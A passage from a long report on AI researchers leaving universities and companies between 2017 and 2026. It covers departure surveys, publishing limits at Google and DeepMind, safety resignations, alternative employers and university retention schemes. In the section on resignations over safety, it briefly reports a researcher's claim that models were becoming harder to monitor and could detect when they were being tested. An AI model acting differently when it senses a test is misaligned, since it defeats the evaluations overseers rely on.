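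The reported hires and losses don't explain the rest. Departments filled 360 tenure-track posts and lost 267 faculty, including teaching staff, so their numbers should have grown. Some of the difference would come from new hires who delayed their start by a year, from professors on leave if departments left them out of the headcount without reporting them as lost, and from departments that didn't give figures for one of the ranks. The decline is therefore poor evidence of an exodus, and it is also a reason not to treat the 20 as exact.

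### Why the reports and the surveys disagree

A survey from 2025 could not have included the professors who made the news in 2026, and the AI Index data end a year before that survey. If departures did speed up in 2026, this difference in timing alone would reconcile the news reports with the data. But the evidence that they sped up is mainly Gonzalez's impression and a list of names. Journalists also look harder for such stories once a few have attracted attention.

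Leave probably matters more in the long run, because the survey has no category for it and it would hide departures in any year. Stanford lets tenured professors take two unpaid years in every seven to work in the private sector, so in principle a department of 40 could have 11 people away at companies at any time and report no losses. If 85 professors across the 109 departments, fewer than one per department, were on leave at companies, people working for companies would equal retirements as the largest group. Part-time work may hide some moves too. Adding everyone in the part-time, other and unknown categories to the 20 would raise the total to 56, or 21% of losses.

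Recruitment could also be heavy in a few departments and absent elsewhere, so a professor at Berkeley may be right about a surge that a typical department never sees. Of the 109 departments, 95 reported no move to a non-academic job. The other 14 lost 20 people between them, which is only mild clustering. But more than half of the departments that the association invited gave no figures on losses. If these included the departments from which companies recruit most, the survey leaves out the worst cases.

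The survey also covers all of computing, including fields in which companies have much less interest, so its low overall rate is compatible with a high rate in AI. If a quarter of the professors worked on AI and all 20 who left came from that quarter, the rate in AI would be about 2% a year, which is higher than the 2021 rate for older AI researchers and within the range that Gofman and Jin's data imply for 2018.

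The survey is also too narrow. Six of the ten people in the table worked in mathematics, economics, philosophy or policy, which a survey of computing departments doesn't cover. Two of the other four were on leave, so even an up-to-date survey with the same categories would have recorded at most two of the ten moves, Koyejo's and Li's.

Companies can also affect universities by hiring people who would otherwise have become professors. Departments left 117 tenure-track posts unfilled in 2025. Asked why posts of all kinds had stayed empty, departments said in 46% of their answers that candidates had turned down offers, and in 21% that they couldn't find a suitable person. If the 46% applies to the tenure-track posts, about 54 of those posts stayed empty because candidates turned them down, nearly three times the number of professors who left for non-academic jobs. The survey doesn't record where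 the candidates went, and strong candidates often hold offers from several universities, so some of those who refused went to other departments.

The prospect of company jobs also affects researchers who stay, in ways that counts of departures don't measure. Stephen Casper, who moved from MIT to a professorship at Harvard, told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of a future working for Anthropic. Casper worries that this narrows the research they choose and the policies they recommend, even if they never apply.

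Some of the disagreement will be resolved when professors' leave ends. Under a two-year limit like Stanford's, a professor who went to a company in the summer of 2026 has to return or resign by the summer of 2028, as Levinstein has already done at Illinois. If Gonzalez is right that most won't come back, computing departments will then have to report the professors they lose this way as departures. Most of the researchers Akcigit and colleagues tracked after they left also stayed in industry, but professors on leave still have a post, so a larger share of them will probably return.

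## 2020 to 2026: researchers who leave companies or choose neither side

Unlike professors on leave, most company researchers have no university post to return to if they dislike company research. If they disagree with their employer about what to publish, what to work on or how carefully to build a model, they have to accept its decision or find another job. Some of these disagreements have become public since 2020, and they show what companies ask researchers to give up. Hardly anyone has counted how many people leave because of such disagreements.

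### Google and Timnit Gebru's paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studied bias in AI, co-led Google's ethical AI team. She wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. The paper discussed the risks of very large language models, including the energy used to train them, the prejudices they pick up from internet text, and readers' tendency to mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google already used a language model in its search engine.

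Gebru and her co-authors submitted the paper to a conference. In November 2020 a manager told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru set conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected and why, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused. In early December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her.

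Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that the authors had given internal reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at short notice, and that internal reviewers normally looked for trade secrets, not missing references. Reuters reported later that month that Google had added a review for sensitive topics and had asked some authors to take a more positive tone. This makes it less likely that the dispute was only about a missed deadline.

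The paper came out in March 2021 with Gebru's name on it, despite Google's attempt to suppress it. But researchers considering company jobs could see that managers might reject a finished paper because of its conclusions, and that anyone who argued about it could lose their job.

### Tighter rules on ordinary results

After ChatGPT, companies also became more careful about publishing technical papers that criticised nobody, because rivals could use them. OpenAI left the model's size, the hardware and the training data out of its 2023 GPT-4 report, citing competition and safety. The Washington Post reported the same year that Dean had told Google's researchers to share papers only after the work had become a product.

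In April 2025 the Financial Times described new rules on publishing research at Google DeepMind. Seven current and former scientists complained to the newspaper of stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) repeats a researcher's remark from the article about Google's 2017 transformer paper: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to protect its teams' ability to do so.

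A six-month delay in publishing a paper can set a researcher back a full year on the academic job market. Universities mostly hire once a year, with applications due around December, so someone who finishes a paper in July and has to wait until January to publish it misses that round.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI. He also thought the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

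Companies' share of papers at AI conferences has fallen, but the timing doesn't match these rules well. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, the share of empirical papers with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and then declined. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) puts industry-funded papers at under 2% in 2015 and over 11% in 2020, followed by a 14% decline, which would bring 11% down to about 9.5%. Companies could still have published more papers each year, because the conferences grew so fast. Submissions to NeurIPS rose 2.3-fold between 2020 and 2025, so if the industry-funded share there fell by 14% and the acceptance rate stayed the same, the number of industry-funded papers would have nearly doubled.

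### The end of the AlphaFold team

Companies also decide what researchers work on. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had moved most of AlphaFold's original authors to other work over the previous year. Some went to projects built on Google's Gemini models, others to enzyme design, genomics or nuclear fusion, and some to Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company under the same parent. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's AI for science, had organised research around single grand challenges, and told the newspaper that "the strategy has evolved", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*.

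The newspaper found that nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, counted 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors, or 45%, as having left. The two counts cover different sets of authors, and Zeki may have treated a move to Isomorphic as leaving DeepMind.

In *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, Randolph (2026) reported that outside scientists were fairly relaxed about the breakup. DeepMind said that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, and the public database is still running. John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold won, thought the company had set itself a clear test, passed it and moved on to find its next mission.

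That is a reasonable way to run a laboratory, but it lets managers choose the mission. Jumper and another AlphaFold author, Jonas Adler, joined a team that was trying to improve Google's coding tools. Within months both had left for Anthropic, as had their colleague Alexander Pritzel. None of the reports establishes whether they left because of the reassignment or Anthropic's offer. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former DeepMind engineer as saying that "anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab". Other staff mentioned sinking morale, cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before the companies go public.

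### Resignations over safety

Some researchers, including several at OpenAI, have left because they thought their employer was building AI too carelessly. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to a team working on how to control AI more capable than people, but it dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed another safety team that October and a third in February 2026, according to The Next Web. Gizmodo reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, the head of OpenAI's robotics division, resigned over the company's contract with the Pentagon and argued that the question of weapons that kill without human authorisation had needed more deliberation.

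Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives were more frightened in private than in the press. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that Coxon also urged other staff to reconsider their work. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the deciding factor was the pressure to win combined with models that were becoming harder to monitor and could detect when they were being tested.

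Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger was giving his personal opinion and did not resign. About three weeks later, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, addressed the UN Security Council. Yoshua Bengio, who also spoke, found their speeches very similar to his own call to slow down.

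David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 launches at OpenAI, left the company after three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and wanted something closer to the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). This does not really answer his complaint, because a company can add procedures and still launch too fast for anyone to follow them properly.

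Some people who resign on principle have given up a lot of money to do so, though they may have other reasons too. Coxon gave up equity in Anthropic to leave. Kokotajlo gave up OpenAI stock worth about 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped that condition in May 2024, after it became public. Like Stern's biologists, they made a real choice with money at stake. But there are very few of them. Zeki tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, and even 50 resignations like these would be about 0.2% of that group.

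### Should safety-minded researchers join or leave?

In October 2026, Bengio addressed an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argues that safety teams at the leading labs are not slowing a dangerous race, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Executives say they cannot stop alone because a rival or China would get ahead. Bengio rejects this argument and says each employee can still choose. He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who expect things to go badly but have "accepted that the whole race is happening" and try to do their own part safely.

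Bengio grants that staff inside the labs have far more information and resources than outsiders do. This is the main argument of those who stay at the labs. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, described the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Carlsmith did not think Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, but joined to help design the character of the company's Claude models. Only the company that trains a model can decide its character, so a philosopher who wants to shape it has to work there or persuade someone who does.

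Hubinger and Coxon agree about the danger but disagree about where a worried person can do most to reduce it. That depends partly on who takes the job next. Leaving does little harm if the company can easily find a replacement who is just as careful. Otherwise, a successful campaign like Bengio's would leave the labs with the staff who worry least. Bengio could answer that a safety team that cannot delay a launch mostly makes the launch look respectable. Robinson's experience gives this some support, because writing 12 safety reports did not persuade him that the company was careful enough. On the other hand, his criticism is credible because he had spent years inside the company.

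Leaving also helps more if researchers have somewhere useful to go. One option is LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that will not deceive people and will follow their safety instructions. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October 2026, and Bengio says it has a plan to raise billions more. $200 million is a large sum for a non-profit, but Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together are expected to spend that much every three hours in 2026. Critics doubt that LawZero's methods will be ready before the companies' models have advanced well beyond them.

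Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas give another argument against joining in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026). They worry that knowledge of AI is concentrating in what they call the "Silicon Tower", and that society will lack the expertise to govern what the labs build. Both have seen colleagues leave. They note that lab staff use models months ahead of the public ones, and that AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day a typical researcher works.

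Their own evidence is also a good reason to join a lab, since only people inside can see the newest models. But the 3.1 days overstates what a professor gives up, because professors can use the public agents. Their real disadvantage is a delay of a few months, which matters a lot for studying the newest model's behaviour and much less for studying how AI affects employment or what a law should require. People who advise governments also need to be free to publish conclusions that an AI company would dislike.

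### Non-profits, fellowships, government and start-ups

Researchers who want neither a professorship nor a job at a large lab have several other options. The table compares what each kind of employer typically offers.

| | Pay | Security | Compute | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Highest, much of it in stock | Managers can close a team at any time | Most | Company decides |
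| Start-up | Mostly stock, which may become worthless | Until the money runs out | What investors will fund | Founders decide |
| Non-profit | From modest to close to a company salary | Depends on donors | Usually limited | Usually wide |
| Safety fellowship | Weekly stipend | A few months | Small budget | Fellows usually aim to publish |
| Government institute | Good for public service | Depends on the government | Public supercomputers | Wide, except for companies' secrets |
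| University | Lowest for postdocs | Permanent with tenure | Usually least | Widest |

Non-profits vary widely in size. A year after leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from foundations, enough to pay a small staff for a few years. METR, a California non-profit that tests what AI models can do, has advertised research salaries from about $258,000, well above the median full professor's pay. Other former company researchers work alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, now does independent research and writes a newsletter, according to Frazier and Adler (2025) in the podcast episode *Scaling Laws*. Researchers who work alone don't need anyone's permission to publish, but they give up a company salary and access to unreleased models.

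Fellowships let people try safety research for a few months before committing to it. Anthropic has advertised fellowships paying $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for compute. Ten weeks of the stipend is more than UW–Madison's minimum annual pay for a research assistant. Anthropic has said that more than 40% of its first group of fellows later joined the company, so a fellowship is often a way into a frontier lab.

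The best figures on former fellows come from MATS, a programme based in Berkeley that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four rounds, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning on making AI safe, 29% were doing such research independently, and only one person was working on making AI more capable. Fellows who had stayed in the field were probably more likely to reply. If nobody who didn't reply had stayed, the share doing safety work would fall from 78% of respondents to 36% of all alumni. The survey question was about the subject of their work, so the figures don't separate safety researchers at companies such as Anthropic from those at universities.

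Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models before release, has advertised salaries between £65,000 and £145,000. Government researchers can see models that professors cannot, but they must keep some of what they learn confidential. Their employer's purpose can also change with an election. The first director of the American equivalent left in February 2025, soon after the change of president, and that June the government removed "safety" from its name.

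Start-ups offer the most independence to people who can raise money. David Silver, who led the development of DeepMind's Go-playing programs, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence. It raised $1.1 billion in its first round, more than five times what Canada and Germany committed to LawZero. Dean and several colleagues left Google in August 2026 to found a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. Fortune (2026) reported Dean as saying that being outside a public company left room for decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. Alphabet, Google's parent, is a founding investor and will supply the computing power, so the new company will still depend on Dean's old employer.

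### Going back to a university

Researchers can return to a university most easily if they kept their position there. Fei-Fei Li returned to Stanford in 2018 after a leave at Google. When LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a start-up, he was still a professor at New York University. Jacob Tsimerman is on leave from Toronto and can go back. Researchers who gave up their positions have to apply as outsiders, with whatever papers their employer let them publish. If they earned the average company premium that Akcigit and colleagues measured for AI researchers, returning would also cut their pay by nearly two-fifths.

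Even so, the number of researchers moving from companies to universities may not be negligible. In the Computing Research Association's survey, about 24 of the 218 newly hired assistant professors came from somewhere other than a PhD, a postdoc or another university, a group that includes people from companies and government laboratories. Departments reported losing about as many professors, 20, to non-academic jobs in 2025. The numbers going each way could therefore be similar, though some of the 24 may never have worked for a company. All 24 are junior, so hiring them would not make up for losing well-known professors.

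### How little anyone has counted

Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of the academics who moved to industry were still there five years later, but that figure leaves out everyone who started their career in a company. Zeki's figures are more recent and cover more people, but they come from public information, exclude managers and executives, and mostly compare how many people a company hired with how many it lost.

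| Company | Hires for each person who left |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, second quarter of 2023 | about 12 |
| Google DeepMind, third quarter of 2026 | about 2 |
| Meta, 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 5.7 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 22 |

A falling ratio need not mean that more people are leaving. If 100 people leave DeepMind each quarter, cutting recruitment from 1,200 to 200 would take the ratio from 12 to 2 without a single extra resignation. To find the share of staff who leave, one also needs to know how fast the company is growing. If g is a year's growth and R is the number of hires per leaver, then

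leavers ÷ staff at the start of the year = g / (R − 1)

Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. Combined with the 2025 ratios, these growth rates imply that 7% of staff leave in a year at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. Both estimates are rough, because the growth rates are averages over several years and many of those who left may have joined during the year. For DeepMind, which grew by 27% a year on average, the formula gives 2.5% with the 2023 ratio and 27% with the 2026 ratio. DeepMind's growth has probably slowed, so the 2026 estimate is likely to be too high.

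Most researchers who leave companies move to other companies. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% may have gone to start-ups, other companies, universities or non-profits, or stopped working.

A proper count of departures from companies would need the number of researchers at each company at the start of a year, how many resigned or had their jobs cut during it, and where those who left were working a year later. Payroll records could supply much of this, but someone other than the employer would have to ask people why they left, soon after each departure. Employment records don't show who turned down a company, as Chandar and Frazier did. Counting those people would require a record of job offers, which usually only the company and the candidate know about.

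## 2017 to 2026: what universities and funders have tried

Universities cannot match the largest company offers, so they have mostly tried to keep AI researchers with things other than salary, such as research money, computers or permission to also hold a company job. Each attempt is based on an assumption about why researchers leave.

| Measure | Reason for leaving it addresses | Evidence on results |
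|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI chairs | Short-term research funding, offers from abroad | Surveys and interviews with the people funded |
| Dual appointments | Company pay, compute and data | Comparisons of papers and of students' start-ups |
| Public compute | Too few computers | Interviews |
| Retention pay | Company pay | Surveys of pay that don't follow who stays |
| Better start-up terms | Wanting to found a company | Investors' accounts |
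| Recruitment from abroad | Funding cuts and visa problems elsewhere | Numbers of posts |
| Judging people on fewer papers | Pressure to publish | Counts of submissions |

Of the evidence here, only the studies of dual appointments used a comparison group. They compared papers and students' careers, but did not test whether professors would have left without a dual appointment.

### Canada's AI chairs

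Canada launched a national AI strategy in 2017 with C$125 million for its first five years. CIFAR, a Canadian research funder, received C$86.5 million of that to attract and keep leading researchers. By April 2019, CIFAR had appointed 46 research chairs (Galang, 2019, *CIFAR expands AI research chairs, announces new research programs*). The chairs work with AI institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto, and get five years of flexible research funding.

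Canada's industry ministry, ISED, reviewed the second phase in its *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025). CIFAR has C$208 million for the ten years to 2031, and there were 129 chairs in 2023–24, which works out to at most C$161,000 per chair per year because the money also covers other research and training. That would pay for a few students but not close the gap with a company salary. The scheme therefore mainly helps researchers who are tired of chasing grants. In ISED's survey, 85% of the chairs valued the flexibility to recruit researchers and students, and 42% said their research would not have happened without the money.

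The main evidence that the chairs keep people in Canada is that 61% of those surveyed had considered a similar position at an institution abroad. But considering a post is very different from accepting it, and the question was about research institutions. The answers show that Canadian universities compete with foreign ones, but they are almost no help in estimating how many chairs would otherwise have joined Google. The respondents also depend on the programme, so they have good reason to praise it.

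International rankings don't settle the matter either. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, estimated that Canada had 10% of the world's most elite AI researchers in 2019, second to the United States, but only 3% in 2022, ranking sixth. ISED attributes the drop to faster expansion in other countries. Canada's share might have fallen further without the chairs, but to find out, CIFAR would have to track candidates who narrowly missed a chair and count how many left.

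The scheme's own funding has been less stable than the funding it offers researchers. CIFAR warned the government that it would soon be unable to recruit more people, although The Logic reported that existing chairs had money until at least March 2027. The Canadian Press (2026) reported in January that the autumn budget had included no new funding for the three institutes. But the national strategy published that June expanded the chairs, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. A researcher comparing a chair with a permanent post elsewhere would have noticed the uncertainty.

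### The 2018 dispute over dual appointments

*Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?* (Matthews, 2018) reported that when Google's DeepMind recruited seven Oxford academics in 2014, three remained professors and Google gave their departments a seven-figure sum. In 2018 Facebook expanded the practice, hiring professors part-time from the University of Washington and Carnegie Mellon for new laboratories in Seattle and Pittsburgh and promising the universities millions of dollars.

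Three computer science professors, Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros, published a blog post that summer arguing that the model was harmful. Patel, Rexford and colleagues (2019) examined the same worries in *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research*, using interviews with senior academics, company staff and officials. The four wrote it for the Computing Community Consortium, which advises on computing research, and one of them worked at Microsoft.

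Their interviewees said that professors used to consult for one day a week, but that by 2019 many spent half their time at a company and some spent only one day a week at the university, often with no end date. A professor with ten PhD students who is on campus for one eight-hour day can give each student 48 minutes, if there is no teaching or committee work that day. Colleagues have to take over admissions, recruitment and other departmental work.

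Students also depend heavily on an adviser's goodwill, and an adviser who works for a company gains if the students' research suits the company. Patel and colleagues had heard of students who quietly complained that they saw too little of their professor because they had not chosen company-related problems, and of others who had chosen such problems to get more of the professor's time. The company may have a claim on the laboratory's results, which a new student might not know. The professor may also have to review a rival company's paper or speak in public on a subject in which the employer has an interest.

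Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, defended the model. He told GeekWire that Facebook took only one or two people from each university and was "not too possessive" about intellectual property. He said its money would let professors spend time on students instead of fundraising. In Fortune (2018), he compared the model to law and medicine, where professors have long practised as well as taught. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London who also worked at DeepMind, had worried about losing independence, but after a year he told Matthews "so far, so good".

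Limiting recruitment to one or two people protects a large department better than a small one. Gofman and Jin found an average of seven AI professors per university across 84 universities. If two of the seven went to work for a company 80% of the time, the university would lose the equivalent of 1.6 full-time professors, nearly a quarter of its AI faculty. Several companies can also recruit from the same university. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told Matthews that he lost 10 to 15 people a year to industry from a faculty of about 200, while only about five came from industry.

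The comparison with medicine partly supports the critics. Patel and colleagues noted that medical journals have much stricter rules on declaring financial interests than computing does. They proposed written agreements on how much time a professor owes the university, a plan for supervising students, and full disclosure of affiliations. They also warned that some company contracts restrict what a professor may disclose. The Max Planck Society, Germany's large network of research institutes, refused joint posts. Its president told Matthews that it wanted to set its own ethics rules.

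Patel and colleagues admitted that they had no objective measurements and called for some. In 2018 and 2019, most of the evidence on both sides was testimony from people with an interest in the outcome.

### Later findings on professors who work with companies

*I, Google* (Yue, 2023) is the best test of how working with a company affects the research itself. It compares the papers that 3,965 AI researchers wrote with a university team and with a company team while working with both. At leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations, and other papers averaged 38. Most of that gap came from which researchers companies hired. For the same person, working with the company team raised field-adjusted citations by 12% to 44%. Applied to the average of 38, that gives 43 to 55 citations, far short of 115.

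Company work also made a paper 54% more likely to be among the 5% most cited, and the increase was larger at companies that published more. This supports LeCun's claim about resources. But researchers may save their most promising projects for the team with the most computers, and people may cite a Google paper more because it is from Google. Yue also found that company involvement moved researchers towards subjects such as language processing and away from problems in medicine, biochemistry and physics, so the critics were right that company work changes what professors study.

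Yue's comparison leaves out students, and the evidence on them is worse for dual appointments. Gofman had found that part-time departures harmed students' start-ups more than complete departures did, though founding a company is a narrow measure of a student's education. Neither result shows whether dual appointments keep professors in universities. Testing that would require comparing professors who hold dual appointments with similar professors whose universities refused to allow them.

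Disclosure has not kept up with the amount of joint work between academics and companies. For *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) checked the affiliations on 58,687 language-processing papers. Over a quarter had a company author, and in 2024 more than a third did. Only 1,574 had company authors and no academics, so about 25% of all the papers had both. These include papers from student internships and ordinary collaborations as well as dual appointments. The field's main conferences still did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, and Bosten and Kleinberg proposed adding a simple statement or tick-box to the submission form.

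The Computing Research Association's *Breadth of Practices in Academia-Industry Relationships* (2025) reports that workshop participants listed dual appointments among the workable ways to address scarce computing and conflicting incentives.

### Public compute

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to give academics access to computers, data and models that they could otherwise get only from a company. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a smaller pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and companies that donated equipment and credits. Researchers apply by describing their project.

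If the whole $2.6 billion were spent on renting chips, it would pay for about 330 training runs a year like the $1.3 million one described earlier. Medium-sized experiments would become an ordinary part of academic work. Professors still couldn't inspect the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic, so the money would remove only part of the attraction of a company job, and only for researchers who need large computers.

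The second phase of Canada's AI strategy set aside C$40 million for computers, but the organisers chose the systems 21 months late, largely because procurement involved so many parties and equipment was scarce. They also took a long time to agree on how to divide the chips. By then, large language models had pushed up demand, and the government had announced a further C$2 billion. People interviewed for ISED's evaluation believed that computers helped the institutes attract researchers, but the evaluation did not measure this.

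Akcigit and colleagues think public computing may matter as much as traditional research subsidies, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. This is a reasonable inference from their payroll data, which show where researchers went, but they have not tested it. If funders had more good proposals than chips, they could test it by allocating the chips by lottery among equally good proposals and checking three years later how many of the winners and losers still worked at universities.

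### Retention pay and start-up terms

Raising salaries is the most direct response to company pay, but most of the money goes to people who would have stayed anyway. Suppose a university gives 100 AI professors $30,000 more a year, and the share leaving each year falls from 2% to 1%. In the first year, it spends $3 million to keep one extra professor. The number of extra professors grows over time, but over ten years the university still pays about $550,000 for each additional year that one of them stays, about four times an assistant professor's median salary.

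Universities can save money by raising pay only for professors who have an outside offer. This encourages professors to seek one, and some will then accept it. At Carnegie Mellon, Moore estimated that researchers with experience building autonomous systems could earn three to five times as much at a technology company. He appealed to idealism instead, and told recruits that they could leave and come back. He also pointed out that a professor works with five to ten graduate students, while company researchers get excited about having one summer intern.

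*New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023), a survey of professors at about 150 leading American institutions, found that differences in research output explained only a small part of the differences in earnings. Large raises for a few AI researchers would therefore look out of place to their colleagues.

Better start-up terms are cheaper, and they could matter to the 62 of Gofman and Jin's 211 departing professors who founded companies. A university usually claims a share of a company based on its research. Joe White of Entrepreneur First, a London company that helps people found start-ups, told Matthews about a PhD student who had given the university 50% of a company and could not raise money until the university accepted 10%. If investors then buy a fifth of the company, the founders keep 72% if the university has taken 10%, but only 40% if it has taken 50%. This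 is one account from an interested party, since White's company competes with universities for these founders. Generous terms might also speed up departures by making it easier to found a company.

### Recruiting from abroad

In May 2025, after the American funding cuts, the European Commission announced €500 million over three years to attract researchers to Europe. Canada's 2026 strategy also includes recruiting AI chairs internationally. Such schemes suit people who want to remain academics but have lost faith in their country's funding or immigration system. Some recruits might otherwise have left for a company, but others would have stayed in academia anyway, and hiring them doesn't increase the total number of academics. Counting arrivals doesn't show how many belong to each group. To find out, funders would need to ask recruits which other offers they had, and ideally verify the answers.

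### Changing what counts as good work

Several reforms are meant to reduce the pressure to publish by changing how employers and funders judge researchers. In 2015 the Computing Research Association advised departments to judge candidates on a few of their best papers. The National Science Foundation lets applicants list at most ten works on their CVs, and since 2013 these can include software and datasets. If a committee reads only a candidate's three best papers, a fourth helps only if it is better than one of those three, so researchers have less reason to split a study into several papers.

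Even if every department stopped counting papers, students who don't yet know where they will work would still gain from publishing another one, because most computing PhDs now join companies and an accepted ICLR paper makes it easier to join a large one. Careful reading also takes time. A committee with 200 applicants and three papers from each has 600 papers to read, so it is tempted to make the first cut by publication count.

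Conferences have also started to give credit for useful work that hiring committees tend to overlook. NeurIPS opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, and an annual reproducibility challenge asks researchers, many of them students, to repeat published experiments. Both efforts, however, produce more papers to review.

The effects of submission limits are easier to measure than those of department reforms. Total submissions to arXiv rose to a record in the first month of its cap, but any effect on careers would take much longer to see. A single department would struggle to measure the effects of its own reform because it hires only two or three assistant professors a year. Several departments would have to adopt the same rule at different times and compare what their students published and where they went.

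### Should universities compete for stars?

In a March 2026 *Nature* comment, Sanders and Schneier urge universities not to copy companies' hiring methods and argue against the idea of a lone genius worth ten ordinary colleagues. Their main evidence is that science is increasingly done in teams. Among publications from 1900 to 2011, papers by larger groups had more impact, even after allowing for self-citation, and the teams of Nobel laureates have grown over time.

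This shows that teams matter, but not that their individual members matter little. Successful researchers attract money and collaborators, so larger teams may also contain better people. Yue's results suggest that individuals differ a great deal, because the choice of researchers explained most of the gap in citations between company and university papers. Jurowetzki and colleagues had seen the same selection, as the researchers who moved to industry had the highest publication totals.

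Sudden deaths offer a stronger test of how much star researchers matter. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly, and reported in 2010 that the scientists' collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. That loss is much smaller than the popular image of genius would suggest, but it excludes the work the stars would have done themselves. Individuals therefore matter, but Gofman's results on student start-ups suggest that a university can recover if it can hire someone equally good.

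Companies can also have good reason to pay very high salaries without believing in lone geniuses. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, a researcher who makes that spending 1% more effective is worth $100 million a year, more than the $62.5 million a year that Meta reportedly offered one person. At a university with a $10 million cluster, the same improvement would be worth $100,000. This is a better argument against universities joining a bidding war than the one about teams, because it holds even if star researchers are as good as companies think.

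Sanders and Schneier want universities to raise stipends and postdoc salaries and to limit the growth of pay for prominent professors. The payroll records give this some support, since researchers under 40 left about six times as often as older ones. The $3 million of raises in the earlier example would give 300 PhD students $10,000 each. But when those students graduated, a company would still offer about $51,000 a year more than a postdoc pays. Raising postdoc pay would affect that choice more directly, and a university could try it in some departments first.

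They also propose that tenure committees reward open-source software, public engagement and advice to governments, and that universities protect researchers from political and corporate interference. They cite evidence that researchers accept about 20% less pay for the right to publish, which would cover only about half of the average pay gap in AI.

Their most concrete example is Apertus, a language model built by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. Its developers released the model, its data and the development process, so researchers can study how training shaped it, which is impossible with a closed model. They aimed for a trustworthy model that respects data licences and covers local European languages, and did not try to match the frontier labs. Projects like this could keep researchers in universities if they want to build large models in the open, but not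 if they need to study the most capable ones.
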